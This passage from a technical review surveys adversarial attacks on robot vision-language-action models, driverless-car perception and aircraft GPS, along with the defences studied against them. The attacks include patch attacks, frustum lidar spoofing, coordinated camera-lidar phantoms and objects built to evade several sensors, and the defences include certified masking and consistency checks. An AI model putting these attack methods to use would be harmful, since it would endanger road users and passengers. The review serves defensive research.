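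In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) retrain only the image encoder so that the model keeps its attention on the gripper and the target object. In simulation, this cut OpenVLA's failure rate under patch attack from 100% to 25.9%, with no extra computation while the robot works.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses joint angles to project the arm onto the image, but it uses the projection to interpret the model's attention rather than to raise an alarm. Strong attention on the gripper is normal, so the program discounts it and looks for strong attention elsewhere. It then tries blurring, greying out or filling in the suspicious areas, and keeps the edit the model responds to best. Under one patch attack, this raised OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 0% to 52.9%. Without the discount for the arm, the rate was still 50.4%, so the joint angles contributed little.

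These trial edits slow the robot's decisions. The average decision took 549 milliseconds instead of 265, and that average includes a pause of almost six seconds for a full re-examination once every 20 steps. The defence also lowered the success rate from 50% to 30% in attack-free runs of the long tasks.

Certified masking offers a guarantee instead of a detection rate. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covers the image with overlapping masks, arranged so that any patch up to a chosen size falls entirely within at least one of them. Masks M pixels wide at intervals of s pixels work for patches up to M − s + 1 pixels wide, so masks 75 pixels wide at intervals of 38 would cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

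Any of the masks could be the one that hides the patch, so the program tries them all. It applies one mask and records the movement that the model outputs, then adds each of the other masks in turn. If the movement stays about the same every time, the program accepts it. One of the masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the accepted movement is close to one that the model would output with the patch out of sight. This holds whatever is printed on the patch, even if the attacker knows about the defence.

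Masking also covers patches aimed at objects, which a check against the joint angles may miss. However, a mask that hides a patch on a cup also hides that part of the cup. The certificate guarantees a consistent movement, but it guarantees a successful one only if the model can complete the task with parts of its view covered. The certificate no longer holds if the patch looks larger than the chosen size, as it may when a wrist camera comes close. With 64 masks, accepting a single movement takes more than 60 runs of the model.

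With this defence, π₀ succeeded in 83.5% of simulated attempts under patch attack. In 61.75% of attempts, it succeeded and had a certificate for every decision. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, both figures were 94%.

### Results on real arms

Most of these figures come from simulation, and the sensor attacks in *Phantom Menace* show how misleading simulation can be. The table compares π₀'s success rate in the simulator, under the strongest version of each camera attack across the four suites, with its results on a block pick-and-place task using a real Franka arm.

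| Attack on the camera | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Interference, false colours | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Interference, misjoined image | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |

The physical and simulated results, which the researchers describe as strongly aligned, both show that the attacks work, but they differ on π₀'s apparent resistance. Projected light hardly affected π₀ in the simulator, but on the real arm it failed nine times out of ten. The task and training data also differed, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but it is a reason for caution about any defence that has done well only in simulation. This study's retrained models and RECLAIM both have only simulated results.

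Comparing the camera with the joints would not detect the microphone attacks, because the joint angles would still match the image. On the real arm, a false spoken instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT from 8 successes in 10 to none, while π₀ still succeeded in 9.

Wang and colleagues tested the joint-angle check on a WidowX arm running OpenVLA, which had to put a yellow toy duck in a blue bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a patch in view. Adding the defence raised the success rate under attack to 16 of 20, and it detected the attack in all 20 of those trials. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to put down to luck, but 20 detections in 20 trials is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 86%. The experiment covered one task and one kind of patch, and the false-alarm rates come from the simulator.

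CertVLA's physical test was smaller still. The model π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, succeeded in 9 of 10 trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with one and 6 of 10 with the defence. The improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be chance, and only three of the six successes with the defence had a certificate throughout.

Yin and Zhang have by far the most physical evidence, with 2,000 trials. Retraining the encoder raised average success under severe patch attack from 23.0% to 67.4%. About one attempt in three still fails, and the retrained model raises no alarm when one does.

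## Several sensors deceived at once

The joint-angle check works because a picture on a table cannot change what the joint encoders measure. In a coordinated attack, someone deceives several sensors at once so that their false readings agree, and comparing them reveals no discrepancy. This can happen on a driverless car in three ways.

A single physical object can mislead the software that interprets each sensor's data. A camera and a lidar may both measure a traffic cone correctly, but if its odd shape makes both neural networks miss it, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

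An attacker can also send each sensor a false signal that agrees with the others. If the camera image contains a false pedestrian and the lidar data contain a false cluster of points in the same place, each seems to confirm the other. Counterfeit satellite signals that all fit one false position pass RAIM for the same reason.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by deceiving only one sensor, if data from the others cannot contradict it. A single camera records a car's direction but not its distance, so false lidar points farther along the line from the camera through the car are consistent with the image.

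### One object that several detectors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged the assumption that at least one sensor will always be right. They designed objects, such as a slightly misshapen traffic cone, whose shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's point cloud. They attacked software from two open-source driving platforms, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, with full knowledge of how it worked. Both platforms run separate networks for the two sensors and combine the results by fixed rules.

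The researchers digitally added each of three types of object to 100 recorded driving scenes. Both networks missed the object in more than 91% of cases.

The physical tests were smaller. A car with a lidar but no camera drove around a 75 cm cube. The lidar network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and an altered one in 1 of 108. The researchers then lost access to the car, so they tested lidar and camera together on a scale model of a road. At 20 positions, the system detected an ordinary cone 19 times and an altered one twice.

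In a simulator, Apollo drove into the altered cone at 30 km/h in all 100 runs, and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so no rule for combining their results could have prevented the crashes. The runs used one road, one cone and one speed, and differed only slightly, so they show that the failure can persist through a whole approach, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

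Cao and colleagues expected that radar might make it harder to deceive several sensors at once but would not rule it out, because an object's shape also affects radar reflections. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested such an attack on a real car with a camera, a lidar and a radar. The car drove towards another vehicle, from 30 m away to 5 m, in two places. During the attack, two small objects near the other vehicle disturbed all three sensors. The researchers knew the car's software and had designed the objects for each place.

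| Share of frames in which the software detected the vehicle | Without the objects | With the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one of the three | Not given | 10% |

The last row matters most because Zhu and colleagues counted the vehicle as detected if any one sensor's software detected it, which is the hardest rule for an attacker trying to hide something. But the 351 frames under attack came from repeated approaches in only two places, so they are much weaker evidence than 351 separate trials.

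The objects worked best at a distance. Beyond 15 m, the software for all three sensors missed the vehicle in every frame. Between 10 and 5 m, the software for at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames. The result hardly changed when another vehicle passed by, when the test car approached from one side, or when its speed varied between 5 and 20 mph.

The newest result comes from simulation. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated artificial pedestrians and added them to recordings of ten driving scenes, 5 to 15 m ahead of the car. One detector used only the camera, and the other was a neural network that fuses camera and lidar data. Unlike the two earlier groups, the researchers worked only from the networks' outputs, without access to their internals.

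| Artificial pedestrian | Missed by the camera detector | Missed by the fusion detector | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Designed to deceive the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Designed to deceive the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Designed to deceive both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

A pedestrian designed to deceive one detector usually failed against the other. The second detector therefore protected well against an attacker who ignored it, but poorly against one who took it into account. Pedestrians designed to deceive both also deceived detectors that were not used to design them. Both detectors missed the pedestrian in 54% of cases when the camera detector was replaced with a different one, and in 66% when the fusion detector was replaced.

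Nobody built these pedestrians. The program calculated what the camera and lidar would have measured, and a real object might look different to both.

### False lidar points in line with a real car

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tested an attack that added false lidar points to recorded scenes without regard to what the camera image showed there. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion models. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but almost 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. These results are good evidence that a second sensor can defeat an attack that does not take it into account.

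The researchers then placed the false points in line with a real car, in front of it or behind it. They call this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a rectangle in a camera image covers. All eight models they tested were vulnerable, including three that use only lidar. For most of the models, almost every real car between 15 and 60 m away could be used in the attack.

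Hallyburton and colleagues simulated many versions of the attack for each car, more than 75 million in total, and counted a car as vulnerable if at least one version worked. The near-100% figure is therefore not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

The false points can also hide the real car. Some fusion models allow only one object for each rectangle that the camera detector draws. When false points lie behind a real car in the same rectangle, the model may put the car in the wrong place. In one example, the model placed the car at the false points although the real car had produced more than ten times as many points.

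Existing checks on lidar data did little to expose the attack. One of them, CARLO, flags a detected car as probably false if the lidar records many points behind it, where a real car would have blocked the laser light. But a real car in front of the false one blocks most of that light, so the lidar records few points behind the false car. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks still succeeded with CARLO in place.

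Another check, ShadowCatcher, examines the empty "shadow" that a solid object leaves in the point cloud. With the four fusion models, between 58% and 91% of the attacks still succeeded, and the check also rejected most of the genuine objects. LIFE compares the camera and lidar data directly, but largely in the flat plane of the image, where the false points line up with the real car. Without running LIFE, Hallyburton and colleagues concluded from its design that it would miss the attack.

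They also showed with real hardware that an attacker could move false lidar points nearer or further away in line with a car. The lidar and the source of the false signal stayed still throughout. An attack on a moving vehicle would have to keep aiming at its sensor, which they had not demonstrated.

### A false image and false points in the same place

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan studied an attack that uses two false signals, one for the camera and one for the lidar, to represent the same nonexistent object. They reported that it succeeded in 342 of 400 recorded scenes (85.5%).

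Instead of producing either signal physically, they cut cars and pedestrians out of other recordings, pasted them into the camera images and added matching lidar points. An attack counted as successful if the perception software detected an object of the right type in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians.

A detector that receives realistic images and lidar points of a car should detect a car, so the high success rate is unsurprising. It confirms that the software had no other way to detect the deception, which is a weakness, but it does not show how hard it would be to produce such data on a road.

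It is also unclear how much altering the camera and lidar data together contributed. Hallyburton and colleagues classify the detection network, PointPillars, as lidar-only, though Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches image information to each lidar point. Khan and Hasan did not run the test with only the lidar data altered, so some or most of the 342 false objects might have appeared without any change to the camera images.

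Such an attack faces considerable physical obstacles. Khan and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with this study, note that projected light weakens with distance and in sunlight, that car cameras filter out much of the infrared, and that a beam that is too bright can spoil the false image. Both signals would also have to reach a moving car at nearly the same moment and stay aligned with each other.

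### From recorded scenes to a moving car

Few researchers have attacked systems that fuse data from several sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025. Seven of them attacked such systems, and three of those seven altered only one sensor. Only 15 of the 48 included a real-world test.

The review attributes these gaps largely to practical problems. Researchers who attack several sensors have to synchronise the attacks, and companies rarely give outsiders access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles. Driving simulators model the physics of false signals poorly, and tests on a closed track are too expensive for most university groups. Expertise is also divided, since a specialist in lidar signals may know little about neural networks.

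Tests on recorded scenes measure whether a detector makes a mistake in a given frame. In a car, a tracker then links detections from frame to frame and estimates how each object is moving, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer. The studies differ in how many of these stages they tested.

| Deception | Tested on real sensors | Sensors moving | Tracker and planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misshapen cone or cube | Lidar on a car; camera and lidar on a scale model | Lidar only | Apollo in a simulator |
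| Small objects near a vehicle | Camera, lidar and radar | Yes, up to 20 mph | Apollo, using detections from the road test |
| Artificial pedestrian | No | No | Neither |
| False lidar points in line with a car | Lidar | No | Tracker in two recorded scenes; Apollo with simulated data |
| Aligned false image and points | No | No | Neither |

The success rate for single frames does not determine how often a tracker will accept a false object. Suppose a tracker accepts an object only after detecting it in five consecutive frames, and a false object appears in 85% of frames. If the frames were independent, the object would appear in all of a given five frames about 44% of the time. If the deception instead worked in every frame of 85% of scenes and in no frame of the rest, the tracker would accept the object in 85% of scenes. A test with one frame per scene cannot distinguish these two cases.

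Experiments on recorded data can also exaggerate what is physically possible. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) criticises earlier work that altered camera and lidar data independently, because the changes may contradict each other in ways that no real object could produce. Cao and colleagues avoided this by calculating both sets of data from one shape. Khan and Hasan did so by placing both alterations at the same point in space.

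The tests with a tracker suggest it is a weaker defence than one might hope. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter that rejected any detection too far from its prediction, as the ship's innovation test did. In one scene, they spent two seconds placing false points behind a car at a junction, so that it seemed to accelerate towards the test vehicle. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false positions and predicted a collision about a second later.

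In the other scene, the test vehicle was following a car on a motorway at a constant distance. The false points moved away gradually, and within a second the tracker estimated that the car ahead was accelerating away. A vehicle relying on that estimate could speed up and close the real gap. The attack worked like the slow drift on the yacht. Because the two scenes were chosen, they show that the tracker can be misled but not how often.

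A tracker can even discard correct detections. When Zhu and colleagues gave their road-test detections to Apollo, its planned path ended in a collision in both places. Without the objects, the car stopped 8 m short. The sensors occasionally detected the vehicle at close range, but trackers commonly ignore an object that appears in only a few frames, because most such detections are false alarms.

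Zhu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a coordinated deception can affect a complete vehicle, although the planner ran separately from the moving car. They tested only at low speeds, in places they chose and with one combination of networks. None of the studies reproduced a whole commercial driving system, with its maps, additional cameras and undisclosed safety rules.

### Does another sensor make the car safer?

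One view is that each additional sensor makes an attack harder. The careless lidar attack that failed against most fusion models supports this, as do the artificial pedestrians that deceived one detector but not the other. Zhu and colleagues also tested an earlier attack, which placed a single object on a vehicle's roof, in 100 recorded scenes. The camera network detected the vehicle in only 1% of cases and the lidar network in 51%, but radar detected it every time, so the attack never succeeded against all three.

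Zhu and colleagues argue that launching three published attacks at the same time, one for each sensor, would be "almost mission impossible", since each works only under certain conditions and for a short time. If an attacker has to solve a separate problem for each sensor, every added sensor makes redundancy more valuable.

Khan and colleagues take the opposing view that fusion gives attackers a new target, since the rules for reconciling conflicting sensor data become a point of failure. The frustum attack supports this view, because the one-object-per-rectangle rule let false lidar points replace a car that the lidar had measured correctly. The camera–lidar network also missed the artificial pedestrians more often than the camera detector did, although the two networks differ in other ways.

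Both views fit the evidence because they concern different attackers. An additional sensor helps most against an attacker who has not planned for it, and may add little if one object can affect all the sensors together. An attacker who uses such an object deliberately creates a common-cause failure. How hard the attack is then depends less on the number of sensors than on how differently they respond to the same object.

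The protection also depends on the attacker's goal. If a car reacts to anything that at least one sensor detects, hiding a vehicle requires deceiving every sensor, but faking one requires deceiving only one sensor. If the car reacts only to objects that all its sensors detect, the reverse is true. Adding a sensor therefore makes one of these attacks harder and the other easier, unless the designers use a more elaborate rule.

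An experiment to settle the question would use one vehicle and add sensors one at a time. For each combination, researchers would try both to hide objects and to make false ones appear, using attacks designed for that combination, and would record the effort each attack required. They would also repeat every coordinated attack with only one sensor altered, a comparison missing from Khan and Hasan's study. They would report how many separate approaches ended in a wrong manoeuvre, rather than how many frames contained a wrong detection.

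Zhu and colleagues propose a less demanding first step, which is to estimate how much a fusion system relies on each sensor. Their method could identify systems that depend mainly on one sensor, like the camera–radar networks described earlier.

### What can still expose a coordinated deception

Checking **motion over time** makes deception harder. A false object has to move as a real one would, and the attacker has to keep the false signals on a moving sensor. If a car drops out of the detections for a few frames, the tracker can keep its track for a while and treat the car as still there. This helps against deceptions that flicker or start suddenly. It did not stop the gradual changes in Hallyburton and colleagues' two scenes, and it does not help with an object that the vehicle has never detected, such as the altered cone.

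**A channel that the attacker did not reach** can contradict all the others, as radar did for the object on the roof, but only if it measures the quantity that the attacker falsified. A second camera at the same position would not help against false points in line with a car, but a sensor that measures distance independently might reveal that the car is somewhere else. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test radar for this purpose. Cao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding cameras and lidars with very different viewpoints, which an attacker might find harder to deceive together.

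No sensor is permanently beyond an attacker's reach. Radar still detected the vehicle with the object on its roof, but Zhu and colleagues then used their own objects to hide a vehicle from radar as well. A defence that relies on one untouched sensor therefore needs a reason to expect that it will stay that way, such as the joint encoders' position inside the robot.

**Authenticated satellite signals** let a receiver check where a message came from instead of whether it agrees with others. Galileo has offered this to all users since July 2025 through its free Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. Its satellites broadcast their orbital data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key, and they broadcast the key a little later. The receiver then recalculates the code and checks that it matches the one it received. Anyone can use the key by then, so the receiver accepts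 only codes that arrived before the key became public. To do this, it needs a roughly correct clock of its own.

Galileo's authentication service makes it much harder to feed a receiver the kind of false orbital data that has misled aircraft. A receiver can also use Galileo as a reference for checking its GPS signals, most of which have no such protection. But the receiver needs software that supports the service, which many older receivers lack.

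The larger limit is that the code protects the message but not its time of arrival, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. If someone records genuine signals and retransmits them, the codes are still valid but the distances are wrong, so a receiver still needs to compare its position with other sources. Authentication also does not prevent jamming or affect what a camera or lidar detects.

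A similar idea for lidar and radar is to **vary the sensor's emissions**. A lidar usually sends its pulses in a regular pattern, and Hallyburton and colleagues note that an earlier spoofing device relied on this regularity to control where its false points appeared. If the sensor changes the pattern unpredictably, it can ignore reflections that do not match what it sent, and a false signal is less likely to produce a convincing object.

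Radar attacks that transmit a false signal face a similar difficulty. According to Zhu and colleagues, some published attacks needed synchronisation to less than a billionth of a second, so the researchers who carried them out connected their transmitter to the radar by cable. An unpredictable radar signal should make synchronisation harder still. None of the studies described here measured how much varying the emitted signal protects lidar or radar.

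Varying a sensor's emissions protects only against false signals. The cone, the artificial pedestrian and the small objects near the vehicle would reflect the sensor's own pulses, so the reflections would match whatever pattern it emitted. A camera normally emits no signal, so it cannot use this defence.

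## What to do when sensors disagree

An alarm from a consistency check is useful only if the machine or its operator responds well to it. Possible responses are to stop using the source that seems wrong, switch to a source not involved in the disagreement, slow down or stop, or hand control to a person. Any of these can make matters worse, and the right choice depends as much on what the machine is doing as on its sensors.

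### A conflict without a verdict

A machine needs evidence about which sensor is wrong before it can drop one. A disagreement between two sensors does not provide that evidence, as the case of the two altimeters shows. Averaging the readings does not help either. If a camera puts the car ahead at 60 m and a radar puts it at 40 m, the average of 50 m is wrong whichever sensor is at fault.

Some control systems act on one sensor without checking it against the others. The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, but its automatic MCAS function originally relied on only one at a time, and pushed the nose down when that vane showed too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the two vanes differed by about 21 degrees, and MCAS kept acting on the faulty one. The crash of that flight and another 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia the following March killed 346 people.

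The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the vanes' readings. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more while the wing flaps are up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. The software does not need to work out which vane is right, because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Engineers call such a design fail-passive, meaning that after a fault the function stops and does no harm. The crew of the A321 with the frozen vanes did something similar by hand when they switched off a second unit.

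Comparing two angle-of-attack vanes does not reveal a fault when both are wrong by a similar amount. The two that froze on the XL Airways A320 were only 0.4 degrees apart. Switching off a function when sensors disagree works only if the machine can do without it. A driverless car on a motorway cannot switch off its perception, so it needs a design that keeps working after a fault (fail-operational), which requires at least one more source.

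### Knowing beforehand which source to doubt

Airline crews near conflict zones also have two position sources that may disagree, GPS and inertial navigation. But they usually know which to doubt, because maps of recent spoofing are available before take-off. The crew guidance in OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) therefore tells them to stop using GPS before the two disagree.

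| When | What the guidance advises | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground at an airport with spoofing | Turn off the GPS receiver, then align the inertial system by hand | A false starting position would stay in the inertial estimate |
| About 45 minutes or 300 nautical miles before the area | Deselect GPS in the flight management system, deselect any hybrid inertial mode, and set the clock to run on its own | This keeps false positions and times out of those systems |
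| At cruising altitude, if the airline's procedures allow it | Inhibit the look-ahead terrain warning | It prevents false alerts where there is no terrain to hit |
| In the area | Report to controllers and navigate by ground beacons or inertial sensors | These do not need GPS |
| Afterwards | Reselect GPS once its time, date, position and ground speed have been normal for a while, for example 10 minutes | Spoofing may resume |

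Deselecting GPS keeps false positions out of the flight management system, but the receiver keeps running and still feeds the terrain warning and the weather radar. OPSGROUP found that crews commonly believe otherwise. The guidance also suggests setting the reminder to undo these changes for a point on the route rather than a time, because the aircraft's clock may be wrong by then.

Fallback systems also have limits. Ground beacons are sparse in many areas where spoofing occurs, sometimes hundreds of miles apart. The flight management system normally uses the aircraft's estimated position to choose which beacons to tune, so a false GPS position can disable automatic tuning of the beacons that should replace GPS. Inertial positions drift further the longer GPS is unavailable. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment by the airlines'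 association, found in a sample of about 370,000 flights that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

Air traffic controllers are the other fallback, and many aircraft need them at once. One control centre received 2,021 reports of GPS interference in the first seven months of 2024. In 382 of those cases, the aircraft could not navigate on its own and a controller had to give it headings. IATA advises crews to check their position with controllers before they start troubleshooting, which is sensible for each crew but adds to the controllers' work.

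### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a car compares its camera and radar estimates of the distance to the vehicle ahead ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If 0.1% of comparisons between healthy sensors cause an alarm, the car has 36 false alarms an hour. For one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the rate must be about 3 in 100 million comparisons.

Raising the threshold lowers the rate but lets larger errors pass. The table assumes each sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m.

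| False alarms per comparison | False alarms over time | Gap that triggers the alarm | Error that the check catches 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 an hour | 4.7 m | 9.0 m |
| 1 in a million | One in 28 hours | 6.9 m | 11.3 m |
| 3 in 100 million | One in 1,000 hours | 7.9 m | 12.2 m |

Giving up only about 3 m of sensitivity cuts false alarms by a factor of 36,000, but this assumes that disagreements come from random errors that follow a bell curve. Many real disagreements have other causes. Glare can blind a camera while the radar keeps measuring. A lidar on the roof may have a clear line over a parked van that blocks the radar in the bumper. Rain can make several sensors less accurate at once. If rain doubled both errors in the example, the strictest threshold in the table would produce about 200 false alarms an hour. The designer could raise the threshold in bad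 weather, but an attacker could then get a larger error past the check.

Waiting for several failed comparisons in a row before raising an alarm also helps to avoid false ones. If errors were independent, three failures in a row at the 0.1% rate would happen about once in 28,000 hours. The alarm would come 0.2 seconds later, and a car at motorway speed travels about 6 m in that time. But real errors tend to persist, because the spray that spoiled one comparison is still in the air for the next. If each failure had a 50% chance of being followed by another, there would be four or five false alarms an hour.

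Even a very good check produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a car were attacked once in a million hours and had a false alarm once in 1,000, about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have ten false alarms daily, and someone would have to decide how seriously to take them.

False alarms can create a hazard on the road by making vehicles brake unnecessarily. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating trucks made by Daimler Truck after 32 reports of false activations of automatic emergency braking, according to its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026). NHTSA closed a similar investigation of Tesla vehicles because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Neither investigation involved an attacker.

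### When people stop believing the alarm

In March 2024, spoofing set off a "pull up!" alarm in the cockpit of an American Airlines Boeing 777 flying over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain on Earth. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) reported that the captain knew the alarm was false.

At low altitude a crew cannot be so sure. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control organisations, describes an aircraft that was at 1,800 feet in clear weather in April 2024, with clearance to land. After a ground-proximity alert, the crew climbed without clearance to 6,500 feet, although the published missed-approach altitude was 2,000 feet. No aircraft happened to be above them. OPSGROUP adds that during such a climb, the collision-avoidance system does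 not give its usual instructions to avoid other aircraft.

Obeying a false alert can therefore be dangerous, but so can ignoring a real one. According to FAA slides, the pilot must either ignore the alerts or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre. The spoken warnings cannot be silenced. In July 2024, OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) reported that crews were getting used to ignoring warnings they had once always followed. The workgroup's final report, two months later, called the weakened terrain warning the greatest safety concern and said that crews were reacting late and might take genuine alerts less seriously.

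This loss of trust is serious because ground-proximity warnings had, over several decades, made crashes into terrain very rare. The workgroup's evidence is mainly crew and controller reports and a survey of almost 2,000 flight crew, so it shows that trust is falling but does not measure how often crews have ignored a real alert.

Spoofing can falsify the alarm's look-ahead warnings, but OPSGROUP reports that it does not affect the older, basic warnings, which rely on the radio altimeter. Under the guidance, crews should therefore agree before the approach to follow every basic warning without delay, whatever they decide about the look-ahead ones. This requires pilots to tell the two kinds apart within seconds, and OPSGROUP found that very few airlines had suitable simulator training.

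### Stopping, and being made to stop

Stopping is a reasonable response for a robot arm, which can usually hold still without causing much harm. The joint-angle check described earlier does even less, only hiding part of one image. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and stopping can be dangerous for a car. Hard braking on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and stopping on a level crossing is worse than driving on.

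Pulling over is not always safe either. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misjudged the accident as a side collision. Relying on that faulty perception, the car then steered towards the kerb as a precaution and dragged the woman about 6 m.

Stopping automatically when sensors disagree can also make a system easier to disrupt, even though cross-checking makes it harder to deceive. An attacker has to feed matching false data to two sensors to make both accept a nonexistent car, but can trigger a stop by disturbing just one, and the disturbance need not be convincing.

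A majority vote among three sensors reduces this problem, because the two undisturbed sensors outvote the third and the machine carries on. It then has only two sensors left, however, and if they disagree there is no majority, even if the cause is an ordinary fault rather than manipulation.

Military spoofing near conflict zones is not known to target airliners, but it disrupts them anyway. The control centre with 2,021 reports also recorded 36 terrain alerts and 8 uncleared climbs caused by GPS interference. Air traffic controllers in affected regions told the workgroup that abandoned landings had become common. Signals meant to disrupt airliners could probably do more than these signals meant for drones, and OPSGROUP expects that they would.

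A graded response gives an attacker less to gain. If a car slows and leaves a larger gap after a brief disagreement, and stops only when the conflict lasts or several sources fail, a nuisance attack delays it but does not make it block the road. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend networks that fail over gracefully when a sensor is badly degraded, though they have not tested them. However, a car that responds mildly to disruption also responds mildly at the start of a real deception.

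Frequent alarms can also lead people to turn off a check. Inhibiting the terrain warning at cruising altitude is a sensible precaution, but a crew that forgets to restore it before descending will not have it near the ground, where it is needed.

### Handing over to a person

A person can help only if they have time to understand the problem. The A321's crew had most of an hour, as well as technicians on the ground, while a driver may have a second or two.

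Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had become too poor and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating how well that software works. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) opened the current stage of the investigation in March. It covers about 3.2 million cars and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before the crash. In each of those crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

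Tesla told the agency that a later update might have affected three of the nine if the cars had been running it. The cause of the late warnings is not yet established. But a system with only cameras has to judge from the images alone that they are misleading, which is hard. A radar that still measured a vehicle ahead would contradict the cameras before any image looked bad.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, breaks the handover to the driver into steps. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the system switching itself off. If these delays total three seconds, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 90 m before the driver has begun to react. NHTSA's *Memo Granting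 IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that Tesla obtained more time in August for some of its answers.

Other cars have nobody to take over. On 3 September Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Such a car must be able to carry out every response to a sensor problem itself.

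### "Which one wins?"

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued for using fewer types of sensor because they can disagree. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Futurism, concluding that the ambiguity increases risk. In the fuller text given by Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, Musk added that Tesla had switched off its cars' radars to improve safety, and that sensor conflicts were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

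A poor rule for settling disagreements between sensors can do harm, as the frustum attack on fusion models showed.

When glare hides a vehicle from a car's cameras, a conflicting radar reading can expose the error. Removing the radar avoids the conflict but leaves the error undetected. Designers also don't have to favour the same sensor in every disagreement. They can give lidar and radar more weight on an object's position and rely on the camera for the colour of a traffic light. In August 2026, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov made a similar point in remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, saying that the sensor types are "not backups to each other" but complementary. However, sensors that measure different things offer fewer opportunities for cross-checking because fewer of their readings can contradict each other.

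Musk's claim that conflicts between sensors rule out highway driving was the easiest to test. Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing on highways, with an employee at the wheel, when he made it. *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025) reports that the company began offering some customers fully driverless freeway rides in November 2025. These rides show that sensor conflicts do not rule out highway driving, but they do not show that cameras alone are inadequate.

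Most of the industry sides with Waymo. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that lidar still works where a camera is "completely blinded" (Fortune, 2025). Uber's chief executive said that all the company's self-driving partners combine cameras, radar and lidar, but acknowledged that this view could prove wrong. These companies compete with Tesla or have chosen to combine sensors, so their executives' opinions are weak evidence about safety.

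Better evidence is scarce. Waymo's visibility comparison, described earlier, was internal and did not measure crashes. Musk's post gave no figures for the improvement after Tesla switched off its radars. A 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla's own safety data may undercount the worst crashes, because a car cannot report a crash that destroys its communications.

NHTSA's investigation is the most independent source so far. In a letter of 2 July, the agency demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The title does not prove what the document says, and without a comparable group of cars with radar, the nine crashes do not show how many radar would have prevented. On balance the evidence favours using several sensor types, mostly because radar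 is well suited to expose the known failures in glare and dust, but none of it concerns deliberate attacks.

### What the rules require

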